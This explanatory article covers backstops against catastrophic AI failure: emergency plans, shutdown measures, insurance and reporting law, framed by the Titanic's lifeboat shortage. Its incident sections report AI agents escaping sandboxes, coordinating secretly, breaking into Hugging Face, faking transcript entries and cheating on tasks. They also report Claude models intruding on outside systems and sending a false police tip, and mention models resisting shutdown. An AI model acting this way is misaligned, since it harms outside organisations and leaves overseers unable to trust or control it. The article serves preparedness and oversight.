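# AI "lifeboats": backstops and contingency measures against catastrophic AI failure

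## What the lifeboat comparison means for AI

An AI "lifeboat" is anything that companies, governments or donors pay for in advance so that people can stop, limit or survive a catastrophic AI failure if prevention fails. The term is a loose comparison with the *Titanic*, which sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats for the people aboard. It has no standard technical meaning, and most work on the subject uses other names, such as emergency response, disaster preparedness or societal resilience.

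### The *Titanic* and its boats

The *Titanic* had 2,201 people aboard when it struck an iceberg, and its twenty boats had places for 1,178. The ship could lawfully have carried 3,547 people. Its owners had still complied with the law on lifeboats, according to *Board of Trade's Administration*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry under Lord Mersey. The Board of Trade, the British ministry in charge of merchant shipping, set the number of boats using an 1894 table based on gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's size, regardless of how many people the ship carried. The top row required sixteen boats for ships of "10,000 and upwards". The *Titanic* measured 46,328 tons, while the largest emigrant steamer afloat in 1894 had measured 12,952. Even with a supplement for emigrant ships, the rules required room for only about 962 people, 216 fewer than the *Titanic*'s boats could hold.

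The Board had deliberately left the table unchanged. Sir Alfred Chalmers, its nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry that the Atlantic trade had an excellent safety record and that newer ships were stronger, with better watertight compartments. Fixed routes and wireless telegraphy had reduced the danger further. He said more boats would have cluttered the decks and needed extra crew, whom the ships would have carried across the ocean to no purpose. Owners were also already doing more than the law required, which Chalmers took as a reason for the state to hold back. Mersey saw "much force" in these arguments but did not accept them as an excuse for eighteen years of delay. He thought the rules required too little, and he took the owners' willingness to exceed them as evidence of this.

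Another provision, Rule 12, halved the requirement for additional boats on ships with efficient watertight compartments. The *Titanic*'s owners never applied for this reduction, but in 1911 the Board's principal ship surveyor proposed to enlarge it, hoping to encourage builders to make each ship "her own lifeboat". After the sinking, he told the inquiry that he now thought the rule should go. The reason is clear, since the rule allowed ships to carry fewer boats because they had compartments, and passengers need the boats only when the compartments have failed.

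The shortage of places accounts for only part of the deaths. The inquiry's *Account of the Saving and Rescue of Those Who Survived* put the number saved at 712 and estimated that only 652 of them had left the ship in boats. That is about 36 to a boat, when most boats could hold 65. One boat with room for 40 left with 12. There had been no proper boat drill, and no law required one. Printed lists assigned every crew member to a boat, but some of the men had never looked at them. Officers avoided filling the boats because they feared that a full one might buckle while being lowered. The fear was unfounded, and a single trial with a full load could have shown this beforehand. Many passengers also refused to get in. Early in the night the ship looked safer than a small boat 65 feet above the water, and word that another liner was on its way probably made waiting seem even more reasonable.

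In January 1914 thirteen countries signed a Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. Its Article 40 forbade a ship to have more people aboard at any time than its lifeboats could hold, according to *Surviving disaster* (2000) by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. The convention also gave each crew member emergency duties and required drills at least once a fortnight. Then the First World War broke out, and only five of the thirteen countries ratified the convention, according to the National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*. It never came into force, although many countries adopted parts of it on their own. A successor took effect in 1933, twenty-one years after the Titanic sank.

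### What carries over to AI

The *Titanic* had too few lifeboat places, nobody had practised using them, and the rules had fallen behind the ships. Fixing one of these failings would not have fixed the others. If the ship had carried boats for all 2,201 people aboard and the crew had filled them no better, the boats would have left with about 1,200 people.

For AI, too little capacity means an emergency team, reserve or insurance fund that is too small for the failure it is supposed to handle. The 1894 table based lifeboat requirements on a ship's tonnage, which officials could measure easily, rather than on the number of people at risk, which mattered more. A rule that based AI safeguards only on the computing power used in training would have the same weakness if a small model ended up running a hospital network.

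Lack of practice is harder to spot, because a written plan looks the same whether or not anyone has tried it. A company may have a working off switch and still lose hours while its staff work out who has the authority to use it. Companies may also be reluctant to shut down a major AI service, as passengers were to board the lifeboats, because a shutdown immediately costs money and angers customers while the danger may still look slight.

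The Board did not change its table until the largest ships had grown to about three and a half times their 1894 size, and AI developers now release new models every few months. An AI regulator today could give all of Chalmers's reasons: no catastrophe so far, better engineering each year, and companies that voluntarily go beyond the law. These are respectable reasons for thinking a disaster unlikely, but they have no bearing on how many people would survive one.

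The comparison also has limits. A lifeboat saves passengers but does not keep the ship afloat, whereas some AI measures are meant to stop the failure itself. The passengers chose to board, but an AI failure can affect people who never used the system. A Board of Trade committee pointed out in 1886 that lifeboats in mid-ocean would save few lives unless other ships or the shore were near. Similarly, a pause in AI development only gives people time to find a remedy. Extra lifeboats can also add to the danger, as critics have argued they did on the *Eastland*, a top-heavy steamer that capsized in Chicago in 1915.

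### Who has proposed lifeboats for AI

The clearest call for AI lifeboats under that name came from William Saunders, who described his three years on OpenAI's technical staff to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024). He was on the company's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future, more capable systems safe. "I really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI," he said of his resignation on Alex Kantrowitz's podcast, as reported in Futurism's *Safety Theater*. He used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like the *Titanic*, which people had called unsinkable and which lacked boats for everyone aboard, or the Apollo programme. When Apollo 13 suffered a major failure on its way to the Moon, the programme had enough redundancy and ability to adapt to bring the crew home. He thought OpenAI was putting new products ahead of that kind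 of preparation.

Windows Central reported that Saunders wanted OpenAI to invest in more lifeboats, such as by delaying the release of new models so that researchers could study their possible harms. That may well be good advice, but delaying a release would help prevent a disaster rather than limit the damage from one, as a lifeboat does. Saunders criticizes the company's priorities but says little about what the lifeboats would be. Colin Lewis likewise calls for "strong safety nets" in his essay *The Titanic Disaster and the Conundrum of AI Safety*, and says openly that it offers no solutions.

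People who do not use the word "lifeboat" have made more concrete proposals. In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, the AI researcher Tegan Maharaj (2025) assumes that AI disasters will happen and recommends off switches, warning systems, quarantine procedures and zones kept free of AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes emergency response plans among the topics that still need research. Barnett and Scher wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects the current course of AI to end badly.

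### Prevention, response and recovery

Saunders's example shows why the stages of protection need separate names. Prevention keeps a failure from happening. Response is the attempt to stop or limit a failure once it has happened. Recovery restores what people have lost. At sea, an ice patrol prevents collisions, a practised crew with enough boats responds to one, and recovery ranges from the survivors' medical care to replacing the ship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes much the same distinction for AI and adds that each function needs its own evidence that it works. A test showing that a model rarely misbehaves does not show how quickly its operators could switch it off.

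A backstop is a measure that matters only if prevention has failed, so the term covers response and recovery. It excludes alignment training, which tries to prevent misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and pre-release testing, in which evaluators look for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public gets access. Both may do more good than any backstop, but they cannot help once a dangerous system is loose.

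Some equipment can be used both to prevent a failure and to respond to one. An operator might use a shutdown switch to stop a model after a worrying test result, before anything has failed, or after the model has broken into other computers. The second case is harder because the model may by then be running on machines the operator does not control. A switch counts as a backstop only if it would work under those conditions.

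### The failures in question

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is difficult or impossible. Much of the present worry concerns agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits for the next question, an agent receives a goal, decides how to reach it and acts, perhaps by running programs or logging in to websites.

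Milder failures have already occurred. A column in the Brazilian magazine Exame, *A história não se repete, mas adora rimar*, reported that a configuration error during safety tests at Anthropic gave internet access to Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation, and that the models entered the systems of three real organisations. One model carried on despite recognising signs that its target was real, while another stopped. The Los Angeles Times, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), reported that leading companies' agents had hacked outside websites after escaping their training sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano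 now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

How close such incidents come to catastrophe depends partly on how loss of control is defined. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation Apollo Research compared existing definitions and found that they disagree on whether control can be regained. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, defines it as having "no clear path to regaining control", while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery. The researchers therefore proposed three degrees, ranked by how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as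 severe as possible, as in human extinction. Backstops would help most in bounded cases and in the early hours of an event that could still become strict.

Stix and colleagues also give a reason to want backstops even if alignment is solved. An ordinary malfunction, like misalignment, could trigger loss of control, and developers could not guarantee in advance that a powerful system would never malfunction.

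Misuse for mass harm is a different problem, because the AI system may be doing exactly what its user wants. A group might use it to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists malicious use as one of its four main categories of risk. Cutting off the user's access may come too late if the user already has the instructions, and much of the response then falls to health services or the police.

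The remaining danger is that services that depend on AI break down, which can happen without malice from anyone. The National Memo's *The Big Whine*, an opinion column sceptical of extinction warnings, describes a hypothetical AI system that ruins a bank's or an insurer's records so thoroughly that millions of customers cannot prove what they own or get their medical bills paid. The column calls such disasters more likely than extinction. Dependence on AI also complicates the response to the other failures, because switching off a faulty system that a hospital or a payment network relies on may start a second emergency.

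Companies set out many of their own precautions in frontier safety policies, which are published rules linking dangerous capabilities in their models to required safeguards. Some of these policies commit the company to assessing whether a model has abilities that could help it undermine human control.

The measures that could serve as lifeboats fall into five kinds:

- An emergency response plan settles in advance who does what when a given failure occurs.
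- Shutdown capacity is the tested ability to stop, isolate or withdraw an AI system fast enough to matter.
- A safety reserve is money, time or computing power that a developer sets aside so that it can afford to pause and work on the problem.
- Insurance, liability rules and compensation funds provide money for damage that has already happened.
- Resilience is society's ability to absorb a failure and recover from it, an aim that extends from backup records to physical shelters and the projects of the Lifeboat Foundation.

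## How an emergency response to an AI failure would work

Writers on AI emergencies have largely borrowed the steps of their response plans from computer security and disaster management. Staff detect the event, judge how serious it is, alert the people who can act, contain it, remove the cause, restore services and learn from what went wrong. The first large test of such plans came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's computers.

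### The plans

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early attempt at planning for AI emergencies, concerned the US federal government. It drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness, because officials in those fields also prepare for threats without knowing when they will come or exactly what they will look like. Loss of control was one of its three scenarios.

RAND, a US research institute, then examined loss of control separately. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urged governments to protect model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. They also urged governments and developers to foster a strong safety culture and build security into AI systems from the start. These measures are mostly preventive, but secure weights also matter in an emergency because a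 developer can switch off its own copies of a model but not a stolen one.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists four stages for handling a loss of control: detection, verification, response and recovery. These closely match a US government standard for computer security incidents. In the response stage, containment halts the incident, and "threat neutralization" removes its cause before anyone lifts the containment. Gruetzemacher covers only response and recovery. He reasons that a response should work even when detection is poor, and that catastrophes may be easier to recognise than lesser failures. But a catastrophe may begin as a lesser failure, and in the incidents of 2026 detection was the first step to fail.

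China has extended its general emergency system to AI. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding and rescuing people, and recovering and rebuilding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that applied the four phases to generative AI services. So far, China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues want to add tests for dangerous capabilities, which would strengthen the first two phases. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes,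 so most of the proposal is not a backstop.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it relied on sandboxes to keep them off the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

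METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

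Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The entries on Hugging Face's response come from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much this mattered. |
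| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents knocked out an internal software service. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and told its maker about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July. |
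| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. | None recorded. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but METR could not establish why. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which it had detected earlier that week. | It had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement. |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the announcement. | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe. |
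| 19 July | At 12:03 UTC a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts. | Responders investigated, and at 17:37 they began stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20–21 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI withdrew the family of research models that had driven the attack. | It reported all of them shut down by 23 July, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. |

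The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models or datasets on its platform.

These accounts don't show anyone at OpenAI trying to end the attack on Hugging Face. The attack faded after many of the agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face removed the remaining intruders from its systems. OpenAI's responders stepped in six days later, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own network.

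METR's inquiry covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's investigation or planned remedies, so the record of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes from the company itself. Even so, the record is unflattering, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from it that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### Detecting the event

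A developer's staff usually have the best chance of noticing a failure first, because they control the machines and can read the logs. They need monitoring on every system where a capable model runs, including those that no customer sees. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this software covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the evaluations involved in the attack.

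OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had already used this behaviour to improve its monitoring methods, and the next incident may look different. Agents may also interfere with the evidence. METR found that agents had learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such false entries, all small in scale. Responders therefore need some records that the agents cannot reach.

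The victim may notice an intrusion before the AI's developer does, as Hugging Face did in this case. It detected the intrusion by using a language model to sort through its security alerts. Its staff then needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. They first tried commercial models, which refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need one.

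Anthropic's disclosures of 9 October 2026 concern much less serious events but are just as informative about detection. During evaluations and internal use, Claude models exploited a flaw in a university's server, submitted a real government form and reached paid public data without paying, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, also sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

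Claude sent the false tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The police had not noticed anything either, because their website had marked the tip as spam and never passed it on (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). That limited the harm but also meant that nobody outside Anthropic would raise the alarm. Claude's instructions forbade it to log in or enter personal data but did not mention submitting forms, so a monitor that looked only for broken rules might have found nothing wrong.

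Anthropic's staff also discovered the three earlier break-ins by Claude models late, when they reviewed old transcripts, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Such reviews are worth doing, but they happen too late to contain a break-in.

### Judging how serious it is

Whoever is on duty when an alert arrives has to decide quickly whether to wake other people or interrupt expensive work. A written severity scale, agreed beforehand, makes that decision easier to make and to defend.

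Stix and colleagues designed their three degrees of loss of control mainly for policymakers. They found no usable definition in AI research or in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so they took twelve scenarios from the literature and rated each on severity (how many people it would affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it would be to interrupt). They used economic impact as a proxy for both, and set the line between "deviation" and "bounded" loss of control at the level of economic damage at which US agencies count an event as national. The researchers say the boundaries are inexact. A duty officer would also find them hard to apply, because nobody knows the economic damage in the first hour.

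Gruetzemacher first asks whether regaining control is impossible or only extremely costly. If it is impossible, a response plan is useless, and society can only have prepared by making its systems harder to take over. If it is costly, responders ask whether the AI system is deliberately working against them ("adversarial" loss of control) or the problem comes from how systems interact ("accidental"). They then use three severity classes to decide how drastic their measures should be. The lowest class calls for closer monitoring or automatic cut-offs. For an adversarial system in the highest class, governments might shut down power supplies and accept catastrophic side effects to avoid something worse.

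The Hugging Face incident is hard to classify under either scheme. Its economic damage was probably small enough to count as a deviation, yet OpenAI needed ten days after the July alert to shut down the last known version of the model family. The agents knowingly got around security controls, which sounds adversarial, but nobody had planned their cooperation, and Gruetzemacher counts unplanned coordination between AI systems as accidental. He accepts that the categories can overlap, and responders should not have to classify an incident before they act.

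OpenAI staff made the mistaken judgement on 27 June, when they let the run continue. The alert may have looked routine because a hacking test should produce roughly this kind of suspicious network activity. The company is now drafting rules that base the response on the behaviour itself, such as attempts to cross a security boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. This seems a better basis for a duty officer's decision than damage, which may not appear until later. The Chinese guidelines also grade incidents, using ten categories and four levels of severity.

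### Alerting people who can act

An alert achieves little unless it reaches someone with the authority to stop the system. In late May, one OpenAI team knew that agents were communicating and reaching the internet. Five weeks later, different people dealt with the outage, and those leading the response did not see why the agents' message board mattered. They wiped it only as a side effect of rebuilding the service. The agents had a new board running the day after testing resumed.

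OpenAI has since promised to specify which teams must join a response, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. On 27 June the run continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff responding to the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 19 July, responders started stopping the runs more than five and a half hours after the first alert. By then, agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage, including some belonging to the company's own security monitoring tool. The agents read them at about 14:43, roughly two hours after a pause under this rule would have begun, at around 12:35. But the first alert concerned unusual activity by internal accounts, and staff linked it to ExploitGym only later. With half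 an hour to decide, they might not have known what to pause, so the rule needs reliable records of which run is using which account.

Companies must also alert each other. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July, but neither told the other that OpenAI's agents were involved. They made the connection three days later, when OpenAI reported the credentials it had found and Hugging Face recognised them. A developer that hears of an AI-driven break-in elsewhere could check its own agents' activity the same day. This requires a list of outside contacts and permission to share technical evidence before legal review is complete.

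Governments may have no time to negotiate who should inform whom across borders. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, recommends ready-made protocols that international organisations can use without waiting for states to agree. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

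### Containing the failure

The developer can contain a failure alone as long as the AI system runs only on machines the developer controls. Once the system spreads to other machines, the developer needs help from cloud companies, network operators and perhaps governments. Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI system would need to operate on a global scale: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Containment means cutting off the system's access to enough of these that it can no longer act freely.

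He recommends circuit-breakers for accidental failures and a planned series of increasingly severe measures for adversarial systems, which would adapt to a fixed cut-off. Circuit-breakers are automatic cut-offs that people can quickly reset, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. They suit failures that end once the connection between systems is broken. Companies and regulators could install them now with little political difficulty. The harsher measures would need approval at the national security level, and first requesting it during an attack would probably be too late.

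Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a small form of containment that the company has already automated. A classifier monitors for attempts to probe or escape a testing environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping the task before alerting a person is sensible in a test environment, where a false alarm only causes a failed run, but in a hospital the same automatic stop could injure someone.

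Maharaj, who came to AI safety with a background in ecology, doubts that anyone will switch off an important system without a replacement, because the economic cost would be too great. She therefore prioritises AI-free zones, more diverse decision-makers and working human backups over off switches. For example, a payment company could switch off a faulty agent with far less hesitation if it had kept staff and procedures for handling urgent transfers by hand. Maharaj wants such preparations at every level, from the neighbourhood to the country, so that one failure does not remove them all. She also prefers measures that carry little risk of their own, which is a reasonable standard for any automatic switch that could cut off an essential service.

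Decisions made long before an emergency also determine how much responders have to contain. Stix and colleagues advise developers and users to consider where they deploy an AI system, what tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. If an agent can read a hospital's appointment list but not change it, responders have fewer places to check for damage.

### Removing the cause

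An incident can recur if responders remove only part of its cause, as happened at OpenAI in early July. Staff closed the flaw they knew about, withdrew the exposed credentials and rebuilt the damaged service, but then restarted the evaluations with agents that behaved as before. Within a day, those agents had found another way onto the internet. Gruetzemacher had warned in general terms that lifting containment before removing the threat would bring back the original conditions.

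The second attempt was much more extensive. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. They also blocked ExploitGym from running. Over the following days, OpenAI shut down the research models and locked away their weights. The company did not find the additional version until 29 July, after it had reported that all the others were shut down. A complete list of running copies would have helped if it had existed beforehand.

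Responders would also have to find material left behind that could let AI agents regain access. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in storage. There is no suggestion that the earlier agents planned this, but Gruetzemacher worries that a hostile system might deliberately hide dormant copies on many devices or persuade people to let it back in. Responders could not easily prove that they had found every copy. OpenAI's search was easier because it mostly involved the company's own computers.

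### Restoring services

Restarting too early can undo the response, as happened when the agents returned on 8 July. OpenAI afterwards let research work resume case by case, with tighter network restrictions and more monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

These were research systems, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing when the systems stopped. Recovery would be much harder if people depended on the failed system or if containment had itself caused damage. In the more severe incidents Gruetzemacher considers, cutting off digital networks could break supply chains, and cutting off power could stop life-support equipment. Hospitals and utilities would then have to decide what to restore first, perhaps while responders were still searching for the cause. Hospitals and utilities therefore need clean backups and a way to operate without AI for some time.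 The restart should be approved by someone other than the manager who is losing money from the shutdown.

Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery by its speed, whether governments have kept functioning, and whether humanity still has real choices about its future. A country that restored electricity quickly by giving an AI system permanent control of the grid would do badly on the last criterion.

### Learning from the incident

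In its first public statement on the incident (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI promised a technical report and said that a board safety committee would oversee the review. The report and its companion post identified causes that the emergency repairs could not have fixed. Elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and training had then reinforced it. ExploitGym's 898 tasks also included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognising an impossible task and stopping.

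Outside investigators can check a company's explanation if they get enough access. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had some 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they often found the agents unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR wrote that, except where noted, this had taken out nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

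A company that can choose its investigators and decline to invite them again has some power over what they write, even if it never uses it. METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations to establish whether particular training caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reported that full inquiries could take weeks or months. After its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic made an initial eight-week agreement with METR, which Anthropic said the two could extend. A response plan could set the terms of an investigation in advance, when neither side knows what the investigators will find.

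### What the law requires

By mid-2026 several jurisdictions had rules on reporting AI incidents and preparing for them. The table follows the description by Zhang and colleagues.

| Jurisdiction | Reporting | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| California | Developers have 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. | Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. |
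| New York | Developers have 72 hours to report safety incidents. | Large developers must publish and implement a similar framework. |
| European Union | The code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. | Companies that follow the code adopt a safety and security framework before they put a model on the market. |
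| China | Regulations require providers to report incidents. | Providers of public services that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment before release. Official guidelines recommend measures for all four emergency phases. |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's governor signed that state's law in December 2025. The European code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must show another way that they meet the EU AI Act's binding duties. The frameworks deal largely with prevention, through testing models and choosing safeguards. California's law comes closer to response planning by including loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should identify, respond to and report, as Stix and colleagues note.

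The Hugging Face incident exposes gaps in these rules. It put nobody in imminent danger of death or injury, so California's 24-hour limit would probably not have applied. OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of the breach, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that the EU's reporting rules may not cover such a model. That would be a serious omission, because developers often test their most capable models internally, with fewer safeguards, before anyone outside can use them.

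How much a deadline helps also depends on how quickly a company detects an incident. If the clock starts at discovery, even a one-hour limit would have made no difference to the first 72 days of the Philadelphia case, though it could have removed the other nine. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, on the day Anthropic published its disclosures, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. A duty to search old transcripts at regular intervals would do more to shorten the first 72 days.

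### Practising the response

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario from a series of exercises about advanced AI. Participants played the US president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a government response. Exercises like this can reveal disagreements about who is in charge or what officials would be willing to shut down, but not whether engineers would find the right machines in time.

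Developers have to test that part on their own systems. OpenAI says it will use automated probes to check regularly whether its controls work. It could also test its staff by staging a harmless escape without warning them, ideally on a weekend, and timing how long they take to stop the run. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and the agents also spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

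## Shutting down, isolating and withdrawing AI systems

Staff who decide to stop an AI system must then choose what to switch off. The narrowest measure ends one running program, and the widest would shut down much of the internet or the electricity supply. Wider measures reach more copies of the system, but they also disrupt more services that people rely on and need the agreement of more organisations.

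### Six levels of shutdown

The times below are rough and assume that the preparations are already in place.

| Measure | Needed in advance | Speed | What else stops | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a process | A list of running copies, and staff with permission to end them | Seconds to minutes | The task in hand | Unknown copies, or a program that restarts the process |
| Revoke credentials | Separate credentials for each agent and a quick way to cancel them | Minutes to hours | Anyone sharing the same credentials | Stolen credentials and accounts the agent has created |
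| Withdraw a model from customers | Central control of access, and an older model to fall back on | Hours | Products built on the model | Copies that the developer does not host |
| Disconnect or power down a data centre | Physical controls and an agreement with the site's operator | Minutes to hours | Other customers' work at the site | Copies at other sites |
| Disable chips | Chips with a built-in control, and records of where they are | Seconds to weeks, depending on the design | Everything else running on the chips | Older chips, tampering and countries that refuse to take part |
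| Shut down networks or the grid | Agreements with operators in many countries, and supplies for the outage | Hours to days | Payments, hospitals and much of the emergency response | Private links, satellites and independent power |

Engineers routinely end processes, which are individual running copies of a program, but it is hard to know how many copies there are. Revoking an agent's credentials, the passwords and keys that let it into other systems, leaves the agent running but takes away much of what it can do. It also preserves evidence that ending the process might destroy. In the Hugging Face incident, agents had created administrator accounts for themselves, so cancelling only the keys that OpenAI had issued would have left them with some access.

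At a data centre, the operator can cut the network connection or the power. Without a network connection, the AI system keeps running but can no longer reach other computers. Cutting the power stops the machines, but batteries and generators normally take over when the outside supply fails, so staff must be able to turn those off too. Large sites serve many customers, and unless the operator knows which machines the system is using, all of those customers' work has to stop.

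Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so the controls at every level should be beyond the AI system's reach. Gruetzemacher recommends physical controls that let people shut down energy infrastructure rapidly.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners for finding weaknesses in their own software. Amazon researchers soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the issue with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary,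 and he did so the same day.

On Friday 12 June, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or remove the models. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, then reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The letter required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States and even as an Anthropic employee. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

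Anthropic also cut off Americans, which the order did not require, because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer that wants to be able to cut off one group of users, such as a criminal network, must collect the information that identifies them beforehand. Otherwise it can only cut off every customer at once.

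Fable 5 sessions that were already running ended with an error, and new ones opened with the user's default model or the older Opus 4.8, as am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reported. Requests from other companies' software failed. Notion, a workplace app, moved its customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8 and went without Fable 5 for 18 days and 19 hours, which Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) lists as a minor outage. A writer for ServeTheHome had to abandon a development project because the older models were much less accurate at it, according to *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic offered partial refunds only to people who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June, and some American users were still waiting for their money when VTC News published *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật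 đòi tiền từ Anthropic*.

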